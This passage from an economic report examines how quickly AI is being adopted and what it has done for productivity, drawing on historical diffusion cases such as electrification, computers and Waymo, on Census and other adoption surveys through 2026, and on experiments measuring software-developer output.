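Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%. If the redesign work is counted, productivity stays level and then rises by 15%. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are reorganising and overstate it afterwards. The dip and later climb give the curve its J shape. Part of the 15% is the return on a year's work by ten people, not a gain from the software alone. A full measure of total factor productivity would count the new methods as capital and attribute less of the growth to technology.

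Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American productivity figures for hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software. After the adjustment, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. Their 2018 working paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. The gap widened because official figures understated growth by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. So although many offices had used computers for decades, the United States had not, on balance, reached the stage at which official figures overstate the gains from computing.

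Given the J-curve, flat measured productivity is a poor reason to dismiss a technology. But a dip is also weak evidence that a boom will follow, because a useless technology that absorbed a lot of staff time would cause a dip too. Forecasters need separate evidence that the reorganisation is working, such as better results at the firms that have finished it.

### Self-driving cars

In 2009 Google started the self-driving project that became Waymo. In October 2020 Waymo opened a service in the Phoenix area that carried members of the public with nobody in the driver's seat. Arizona had put up few legal obstacles, so the project probably spent most of those eleven years getting the cars to drive safely by themselves.

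California regulators allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at any hour, in August 2023, almost three years after the Phoenix opening. Part of that delay was technical, because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive than Phoenix's suburbs. *My AI Opinions* estimates that regulation delayed Waymo by about five years. This rough comparison of the two cities suggests a regulatory delay of three years at most in San Francisco, though the delay is longer anywhere that still refuses permission.

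Since then the company has had to expand its fleet and open in new cities. On 1 September 2026 it started services in Tampa, San Diego and Denver. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas with commercial driverless service and reports Bloomberg's estimates of the fleets, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The ten areas with a numerical estimate have at least 3,600 cars in total.

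Waymo now expands quickly where it already operates. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is up to a sixth of the area it served in September. Waymo can probably expand this fast partly because better driving software can go to every car at once.

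*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state. That is about 51,000 rides a day, or one for every 760 or so Californians. Based on Bloomberg's fleet estimates, each car gave at most about 24 rides a day. At that rate, a service offering a million rides a day would need more than 40,000 cars. Hubbard also found that nearly half the miles Waymo drove carried no passenger. Waymo has to address this through pricing, depots and where cars wait for customers, as well as through the quality of its software.

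By these dates, technical limitations account for roughly eleven of the seventeen years since 2009. Regulation accounts for up to three more in San Francisco, and building fleets for much of the rest. These figures are approximate because Waymo kept improving its cars while it waited for permits and bought vehicles. Narayanan's World Bank lecture, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats self-driving as an example of adoption limiting innovation, since the systems had to learn by doing. If he is right, having few cars on the road caused some of the eleven years of technical delay.

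### Two faster changes

Britain electrified its factories later than the United States but then caught up quickly. It had many small electricity companies and few large networks until Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926. Most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, electric power was about as widespread in British manufacturing as in American.

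David and Wright attribute the speed of Britain's electrification to its position as a follower. By the late 1920s its manufacturers could buy motors and copy factory layouts that Americans had spent decades working out. They mainly lacked cheap power from a network, which a single public body supplied. But Britain gained less from electrification than the United States did. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War but far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that schooling and management explain much of the gap, so a country that catches up in its use of a technology may still lack other things it needs to benefit as much.

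Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many doctors moved appointments to video or telephone within weeks. The technology already worked and most patients had a suitable device. The main obstacles had been rules about payment and privacy, and the habit of meeting in person. Governments and insurers relaxed the rules, and fear of infection overcame the habit. This case shows how fast people can change when the technology and its complements are already in place. It is a poor guide to changes that require new buildings or redesigned work, because a video appointment is still a conversation between the same doctor and patient.

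### How much of the delay was diffusion?

The table sorts the main causes of delay in each case. It reflects a judgment about which causes mattered most, since nobody has measured most of them on a common scale.

| Case | Immature technology | Missing complements | Rules and habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American factories, 1883–1929 | Large: weak early motors, machines designed for belts | Large: power networks, new buildings, finance | Moderate: local regulation of power companies, old ideas about factory design |
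| Computers, 1970s–2004 | Large: slow, expensive machines | Large: software for particular jobs, redesigned work | Moderate: routines in established firms |
| Self-driving taxis, 2009–2026 | Largest until about 2020 | Largest since: cars, depots, local preparation | Up to three years in San Francisco |
| British factories, 1926–1939 | Small | Large until the grid opened | Small after 1926 |
| Remote medical appointments, 2020 | Small | Small | Large, until the rules changed |

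In all three slow cases, the invention was still improving. The electric motor that a factory owner refused in 1890 was a very different machine from the one he bought in 1925. Counting all those years as slow diffusion overestimates how long people take to adopt a technology once it is good enough.

As with adoption lags, the length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date. Electric motors supplied half of the mechanical drive in American factories by about 1918, 35 years after their first use in a factory but only about 14 years after 1904. By 1904, most engineers believed that individual motors would eventually run nearly all large machines. Alexander's diffusion gap also starts from a technology that is already capable, so the shorter figure is the closer comparison. Even 14 years may be too long, since most machine tools still weren't designed for motors in 1904.

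This weakens one common argument for a slow transition to AI, which is based on the forty-odd years between the first electric motors and the productivity boom. But capable AI wouldn't necessarily spread at once. Damron's mills and the British grid show that a lack of finance or power lines can delay the spread of good technology for years. Some of the improvement also depended on adoption. Power companies built larger and cheaper stations only as they won more customers, so forecasters can't cleanly separate the years of invention from the years of diffusion.

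David and Wright also warn against predicting the future of computers from the path of electricity. How fast a technology spreads depends on decisions that firms and governments have not yet made, and two technologies may follow similar curves for quite different reasons. Past cases are more useful for identifying what could cause a delay than for estimating how long it will last.

### Complements that AI could supply

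Alexander objects that advanced AI could provide many of its own complements. A company that bought computers also needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software. He expects AGI to do that work itself, so a firm could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the firm's systems the next. The AI could also plan staff training.

Electrification offers a small precedent for sellers supplying expertise along with the technology. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. Devine credits such services with helping unit drive spread, especially among small firms and in new buildings. Power companies had less success with manufacturers that already generated their own electricity, because few wanted to write off working equipment early.

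The J-curve example supports the same conclusion. The hidden investment there is ten people's time for a year. If an AI did most of the redesign and only two workers had to leave their usual jobs, measured productivity would fall by 2% instead of 10%, and the firm might also finish sooner. Alexander's objection is therefore strongest for delays like those with computers, where the missing complements were mostly software and know-how.

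This argument is weaker where adoption depends on physical equipment or permission. The driving software in a Waymo car is itself AI, but the company still needs a car for every couple of dozen rides a day. Alexander accepts that regulation could slow adoption a great deal, and attributes to it almost all the chance of a diffusion gap longer than ten years. An office has less equipment to replace than a cotton mill, so AI might spread through office work faster than motors spread through factories. But like the HATCH data, these cases don't include a technology that could install itself, so they can't show how much faster.

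## Surveys and usage records of AI adoption

The Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, while a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta gave 78% and a survey of workers gave 41%. Allen (2026) compared the three figures for the Federal Reserve in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* and concluded that each is a reasonable measure of something different.

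### Why the estimates differ

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 1.2 million firms in rotating groups and gets about 20,000 responses every two weeks. It counts each firm once, and 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, so the result mostly describes small businesses. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty weights each firm by its number of employees, so its 78% figure is the share of workers whose employer uses AI. A company with 10,000 staff adds all 10,000 to the count even if only the marketing department uses AI. The Real-Time Population Survey asks people whether they use generative AI in their own jobs.

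Weighting by employment raises the measured rate of AI use because large firms use AI more and employ most workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but have 56% of the jobs. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the Bureau's results up to early October 2026 and found that about 41% of these large firms used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees. The overall rate is about 23% when size groups are weighted by number of firms and about 34% when they are weighted by number of jobs.

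The Bureau found a similar difference when it added a longer set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms in this supplement used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%.

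Much of the remaining gap probably comes from which firms answered. John Haltiwanger, who worked on the supplement study, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that he and his colleagues found rates of 50% to 70% in the Census data for larger firms in industries that use AI heavily, such as information and professional services. He thinks the executive surveys have a similar mix of firms. If so, 78% is too high for the whole workforce, which includes many people in shops, restaurants and warehouses.

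Respondents who don't know whether their firm uses AI are a smaller problem for the Census survey. In late 2025, about 10% to 11% said they didn't know, and even if all their firms used AI, the Bureau's rate would have been only about 29%. Executives may also feel pressure to report using AI, although Allen found no direct evidence of how much this matters.

Other sources measure AI use differently. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Ramp, a financial technology company, counts the businesses on its spending platform that pay for an AI product in a given month. The investor Benaich compares such measures in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) and points out that Ramp's records omit free tools and purchases made elsewhere, and that a firm may pay for a subscription its staff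 rarely use.

| | Census business survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty | Real-Time Population Survey | Four-country executive survey | Ramp payment records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose use | US firms with employees | US firms | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | US businesses on Ramp's platform |
| What counts | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Firm has adopted AI | Generative AI for one's own job | Firm actively uses AI | A payment for AI that month |
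| Rate is a share of | Firms | Workers, by employer | Workers | Firms | Businesses |
| Date | Early October 2026 | November 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Published February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Estimate | 24.6% | 78% | 45% | 69% | 55.9% |

Surveys find higher rates of AI use when they ask about a longer period. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every working day that week. The rate is higher still when personal use is included. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of adults under 65 used generative AI at work or outside it, up ten percentage points in a year.

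The Census survey is the best of these sources for the share of businesses using AI because it covers small firms properly. The worker survey is more useful for judging how far AI has entered people's jobs. Allen suggests treating the 78% as an upper bound on the share of people who could have access to AI tools at work.

### Changes in the Census question

Before November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argued that the old wording confused software companies and missed the use of AI in finance, sales and customer service. According to Esposito and Zhang, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% just before the change to 17% just after it.

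The increase varied by industry. According to Allen, the rate rose 159% in manufacturing, from roughly 5% to 12%, but only 47% in professional services. A factory that used AI to write adverts could reasonably have answered no to the old question, while a consultancy doing the same for a client would have answered yes. The change of question is a clear break in the series, so the jump can't be treated as growth.

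The old question also contributed to reports that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from Census data in late 2025 that the employment-weighted adoption rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and that it had fallen sharply among the largest firms. It also cited a survey by Jon Hartley and colleagues in which the share of Americans using AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. But the slowdown didn't last in most of the data. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the Census rate under the new question rose from about 30% in early 2026 to about 41% in October.

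Surveys of workers still give conflicting results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that recent results from Hartley and colleagues show AI use at work falling, while two other surveys show it rising towards 50%.

#### From "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". From 19 October, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explained in brackets that this meant AI. A firm that answers yes may be using only an ordinary chatbot, so the answers are not evidence that superintelligence exists.

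IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* compared the first results with the previous survey. The share of firms that said they use AI fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, the share that said they don't fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, and the share that answered "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share answering yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

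*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's figures from the consultancy Kent Applied, lists the overall rate in the next survey as 25.0%. If the average growth since November 2025 had continued, the two rates would have been about 24.9% and 25.2%. The actual results are well within the usual noise, since the rate had fallen by 1.4 points between two surveys earlier in the year. So the new wording probably hasn't changed the rate much, though it seems to have confused some firms.

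Even so, the old and new questions are not identical. The Bureau also replaced its examples of AI, which had included machine learning and voice recognition, with more familiar uses such as marketing, coding and customer service. The new examples could have reminded some firms that they use AI while the new name put others off saying so, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. Kent Applied starts a new line on its chart at this point, and growth calculations are safest if they end with the previous survey.

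Sources can also date the same survey result differently. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives a rate of 19.8% for the period ending 3 May 2026, whereas Kent Applied gives 19.5% for that date and 19.8% for 19 April. Both are correct, because the Bureau used the date on which it finished collecting answers, and Kent Applied used the end of the two weeks that firms were asked about.

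### How much people use it

AI use within firms is often narrow. In the Census supplement, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, and in 65% of those firms they used it for three or fewer kinds of task. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found workers using AI at firms that hadn't formally adopted it, and firms that had adopted AI but whose workers didn't use it for their own tasks.

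The Real-Time Population Survey shows a similar pattern across occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But in fewer than 3% of tasks, at least half of the people who do the task use AI for it. For almost every task, then, most of the people who do it don't use AI.

In a survey of seven countries in January and February 2026, the St. Louis Fed found that 43.0% of American workers used AI for their jobs, and that AI use took up 5.2% of all American workers' hours. If AI users work about as many hours as everyone else, they spend roughly 12% of their work time using it, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week. Executives may use it less. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

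Countries with similar shares of workers using AI can differ much more in the share of work hours spent using it. In Britain, 36.3% of workers used AI, and the American rate was only 18% higher. But American workers spent roughly twice as large a share of their work hours using it as British workers did.

#### Records from ChatGPT

Survey answers depend on people's memory, so usage records are a useful check. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. It measured use in output tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. Total use grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had already adopted the product by June 2025.

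If total use in June 2025 is set at 100, it had reached about 700 by March 2026, with about 400 from existing customers and 300 from new ones. Existing customers, whose use rose from 100 to about 400, therefore accounted for half of the increase. Their use doubled about every four and a half months, while the share of American firms using AI grew by less than half in a year. Adoption rates can therefore rise slowly while the amount of AI that firms use rises very quickly.

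Use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers, whether they had signed up two years before or recently. Chatterji and colleagues think something affected all customers at once, because if the growth had come only from organisations gradually learning to use the product, use should have accelerated at different times for those that joined at different times. Better models or features are an obvious candidate, though the study doesn't identify the cause.

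Many kinds of worker in these organisations used AI. Six months after adoption, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users at the average firm, and executives, founders and partners about 9%. Job titles were missing for many users, so the true shares could be different. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. More than half of users wrote documents or technical text with AI, and nearly half used it for technical digital work.

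These records have other limits. All of the researchers worked for OpenAI, as employees or paid contractors. American public companies that bought the product had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for those that didn't, so the customers are far from typical firms. Tokens are an imperfect measure of use, because longer answers raise the total even if people ask no more questions. The sevenfold growth is good evidence that large customers are using AI much more, but it doesn't show that they are getting seven times as much work done with it.

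### Extrapolating the Census figures

The Census series can give a rough idea of how long AI might take to spread across firms. The rate rose from 17.3% for the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6% for those ending 4 October 2026, a period of 0.88 years. The survey question stayed the same throughout.

Assume that use follows a logistic curve and that every firm will eventually use AI. The steepness of the curve, k, is then the change in the logarithm of users divided by non-users, per year:

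k = [ln(24.6/75.4) − ln(17.3/82.7)] / 0.88 ≈ 0.50

The growth duration, the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, is 4.39/k, or about 9 years. On this curve, half of firms would use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033.

The choice of surveys makes little difference. Comparing the average of the first six surveys with that of the last six gives a growth duration of about 9.1 years. The old question gives nearly the same speed, since a rise from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025 implies a k of about 0.5. But joining the two questions into one series would be a serious error. A rise from 10% in October 2025 to 24.6% a year later would give a growth duration of about 4 years, and much of that speed would come from the change in wording.

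The ceiling matters much more, because the same rise covers a larger part of the journey if fewer firms will ever use AI.

| Assumed ceiling | k | Growth duration | Reaches 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of firms | 0.50 | 8.7 years | 2033 |
| 75% of firms | 0.55 | 8.0 years | early 2032 |
| 50% of firms | 0.69 | 6.4 years | about the start of 2030 |
| 30% of firms | 1.37 | 3.2 years | spring 2027 |

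Assuming a lower ceiling makes adoption look faster, but only because growth would stop sooner. The data are already evidence against a ceiling of 30%. On that curve, growth should have been slowing since use passed 15%, but use rose by 3.3 points in the 26 weeks to mid-May and by 4.0 points in the next 20 weeks. A ceiling of 50% is harder to rule out, since growth on that curve would only now be at its fastest. The recent acceleration was greater than the curve with a 100% ceiling would predict. Using only the surveys since mid-May gives a growth duration of about 7 years, but there are too few of them to establish a new trend.

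Firms have so far predicted their near-term use of AI quite well. In the supplement, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate in July 2026 was just under 22%. Allen found a similar match in the first half of 2025. Firms may be much worse at predicting their use in 2033.

A growth duration of 9 years would be fast compared with the technologies in HATCH, where the median digital technology took about 17 years and technologies adopted mainly by firms took about 27. But the figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a restaurant that asked a chatbot to write one advert in the past fortnight counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. The curve could reach 90% in 2033 while most firms still use AI for only a few tasks. Alexander's diffusion gap would then be far from over, since it ends when AI does half of knowledge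 work jobs.

The curve also assumes that firms will respond to future AI much as they have responded to the AI of 2025 and 2026. People who expect AGI soon have good reason to reject that assumption. If a much more capable system went on sale in 2029, firms might adopt it faster than the curve implies. The simultaneous acceleration among ChatGPT customers is a small sign that use can change quickly when the product changes. The extrapolation also can't predict when a much more capable system will exist.

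### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used their Real-Time Population Survey to compare the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. Their paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, measures each technology from the launch of its first mass-market product. By late 2024, workers had taken up generative AI about as fast as they had the personal computer. When use at home was included, generative AI had spread faster than either the computer or the internet. According to VentureBeat, 39.4% of adults under 65 used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

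AI is ahead of the personal computer in that comparison because people adopted it faster at home. Most people in 2022 already had a device that could run a chatbot, so this lead is weak evidence that firms will reorganise faster than they did for computers.

Many people base the claim that AI is spreading unusually fast on a different figure. ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart of this comparison. They point out that ChatGPT was free and useful from the first day, while Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee.

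They also argue that growth in the first two months mostly measures how many curious people will try something in the news. ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. Threads, a social media app that grew at least as fast at launch, turned out to be somewhat disappointing. Two months is also far too short for anyone to have reorganised their work.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. That count covers several products, so it isn't directly comparable with the early ChatGPT figures, but it is so much larger that it suggests ChatGPT's appeal wasn't mainly limited to curious early adopters. Use remains very uneven, exceeding 50% of the population in some countries but probably falling below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin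 America.

#### When to start counting

Like adoption lags, comparisons between AI and earlier technologies depend on the starting date. For computers, Esposito and Zhang count the microprocessor in 1971 as the breakthrough, the Apple II and its rivals in 1977 as the first usable products, and the IBM PC in 1981 as the mass-market standard. Their AI equivalents are AlexNet, an image-recognition system (2012); GPT-2, an OpenAI language model (2019); and ChatGPT (November 2022).

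The table applies these dates to the share of workers using each technology for their jobs. Esposito and Zhang give only one starting date for the internet, its commercial opening in 1995.

| Share of workers | Years since breakthrough | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers: 25% in 1984 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Computers: 46% in 1993 | 22 | 16 | 12 |
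| Internet: 42% in 2001 | none given | 6 | none given |
| Generative AI: 45% in mid-2026 | about 13½ | about 7 | about 3½ |

Generative AI reached about 45% of workers in less time than computers did whenever both are counted from the same stage of development. It was also faster if the count starts with GPT-2 for AI and the IBM PC for computers, taking about 7 years compared with 12. AI was slower only if the count starts with AlexNet for AI and the IBM PC for computers, which compares a research breakthrough with a finished product. Compared with the internet, AI was slightly slower counting from GPT-2 and much faster counting from ChatGPT. ChatGPT is probably the better starting point for office work, since GPT-2 could continue a passage of text but was of little use to most employees.

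The Census Bureau asked about any computer, so its figures also include people who worked at terminals connected to older, larger machines. Personal computers alone would have taken longer to reach the same share of workers. So AI has very likely reached workers faster than the personal computer did, even though the late-2024 figures showed the two roughly level.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about hours is harder to answer. Someone who used a computer at work in 1984 might have been a booking clerk who sat at one all day, whereas the average AI user in early 2026 used AI for about an eighth of their working time. If many early computer users were like that clerk, computers could have taken up a larger share of work hours in 1984 than AI does now, despite having fewer users. The share of work hours spent using AI has grown, from between 0.5% and 3.5% in August 2024 to 5.2% in early 2026,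 so the objection is weaker than it was. Testing it properly would require data on how long people used computers in the 1980s, but the Census question recorded only whether they used one.

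## Experiments and output data: what AI use has produced so far

American workers spent about 5% of their working hours using AI in early 2026. If they got a quarter more done in those hours, and nothing else limited output, total output would be about 1.3% higher than without AI. A quarter is a reasonable guess for single tasks, since *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts most estimates between 15% and 50%. But the gains are smaller for finished products than for single tasks, and smaller still for firms' sales.

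### Faster tasks

Cui and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company. They chose at random who could use an AI tool, so the results don't depend on who was keenest to try it. Developers with the tool produced 26% more on average, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the gain was larger for those who had joined recently. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no measurable gain. The tool only suggested code as a developer typed, so the trial didn't test agents, which can carry out a whole task on their own.

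Studies of customer service show a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI raised the productivity of support agents by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% for novices. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that the best agents answered faster with AI but gave worse service, as measured by customers' ratings and how often customers had to try again.

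Experienced developers fared worse in a trial that METR (2026) ran in early 2025 and has since repeated. Sixteen developers on major open-source projects listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers were unwilling to work without AI, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR thinks that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, and by more than the trial measured,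 but it considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work ranged only from a factor of 1.4 to 2. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among a different group in its first trial. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that perceived and actual gains had differed before.

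### From written code to finished software

Developers save their changes in batches called commits. They submit finished work as a pull request, which colleagues usually review before adding it to the program, and later they package the program as a release. Demirer and colleagues measured these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

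The table gives their estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

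Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The increase is smaller for commits than for lines of code partly because AI can write a lot of code for a small change. The choice of unit is a weaker explanation for why releases rose less than pull requests, although each release may now contain more new features. Some of the measured increase could also come from changes other than AI, because the study compares people a year apart. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and the results supported their approach.

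The number of new apps broadly increased from mid-2025 across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps didn't reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where AI might be worth more.

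*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an earlier analysis in *Science*, found a much smaller effect on output. It used a program trained to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States, but this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The 180% figure isn't directly comparable, because it describes people who had adopted the newest agents. The *Science* study also found that AI seemed to benefit senior developers, whereas Cui and colleagues found larger gains among recent hires.

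#### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

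AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how it changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Estimates of the average effect since adoption vary more, from 14% to 42%. The lowest two, 14% and 18%, come from methods designed for cases where people adopt at different times, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI very likely raised output, but by an uncertain amount.

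A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into more pull requests. That should have made pull requests smaller, but the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers merely gamed the target, but they don't measure how useful the extra code was.

The number of pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which implies that the number without human review rose about ninefold. Automated review filled much of the gap, growing from 19% to 84% of pull requests. Even so, developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but other damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, could take longer to appear.

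The company also had unusually good conditions for using AI, including unlimited budgets for tools and many new projects. Its monthly spending on Claude Code, an AI coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. He and his colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company would achieve.

### Effects on firms

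In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, run between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% of executives said AI hadn't changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. Since 69% of the firms used AI, at most about one in six executives at those firms had noticed a change. The average gain was 0.29%, though this is approximate because executives chose from five ranges and Yotzov and colleagues assigned a value to each. The average effect on employment was close to zero.

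The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.3%. These forecasts deserve some weight, because executives in the American and British surveys have predicted their firms' sales and employment a year ahead quite well. But those forecasts were mostly about ordinary business, and a new technology may be harder to judge. British executives raised their expected gain from 1.5% to 1.9% in less than a year.

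*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) asked nearly 750 American financial executives similar questions. On average, they thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI imply a gain of only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% elsewhere.

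Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably arises because revenue takes time to catch up and doesn't yet reflect better quality. The executives may also be overestimating what AI does for them. Revenue at the same firms over the next year or two would help show how much each explanation matters. If revenue is just lagging, measured productivity should rise towards the executives' estimates even if AI doesn't improve further.

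### National productivity

American productivity growth rose in 2024 and 2025, and some economists credit AI with part of the increase. Baslandze and colleagues consider AI's role unclear. If the gains implied by their survey held across the economy, AI would have added roughly half a percentage point to growth in 2025, a sizeable part of a normal year's growth. The average gain in the four-country survey is only 0.1 percentage points a year, which would be almost impossible to detect in national figures.

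The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to AI. If AI use took up 2% of American work hours in August 2024, the middle of the estimated range, people would have had to produce 50% more in those hours to raise national output by one percentage point. A 50% gain is at the top of the range for single tasks, and some of that gain may be lost before the product is finished.

Economists can't compare the United States with an otherwise identical country that has no AI, and other things changed in the same years. For example, Yotzov and colleagues note that Americans have started businesses at a much higher rate since 2021 than before the pandemic. New firms might raise productivity whether or not they use AI. And because of the J-curve, flat official productivity figures wouldn't prove that AI had done nothing.

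Projections for the next decade differ widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over the whole ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use a similar method and estimate gains of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani project that generative AI could add 1.5 points a year to labour productivity, which would compound to about 16% over a decade. Part of the difference arises because Briggs and Kodnani measure labour productivity, which can also rise when workers get more equipment. The rest depends mainly on how many tasks AI will help with and how much it will save on each, neither of which can be determined from current national figures.

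### Why the gains shrink

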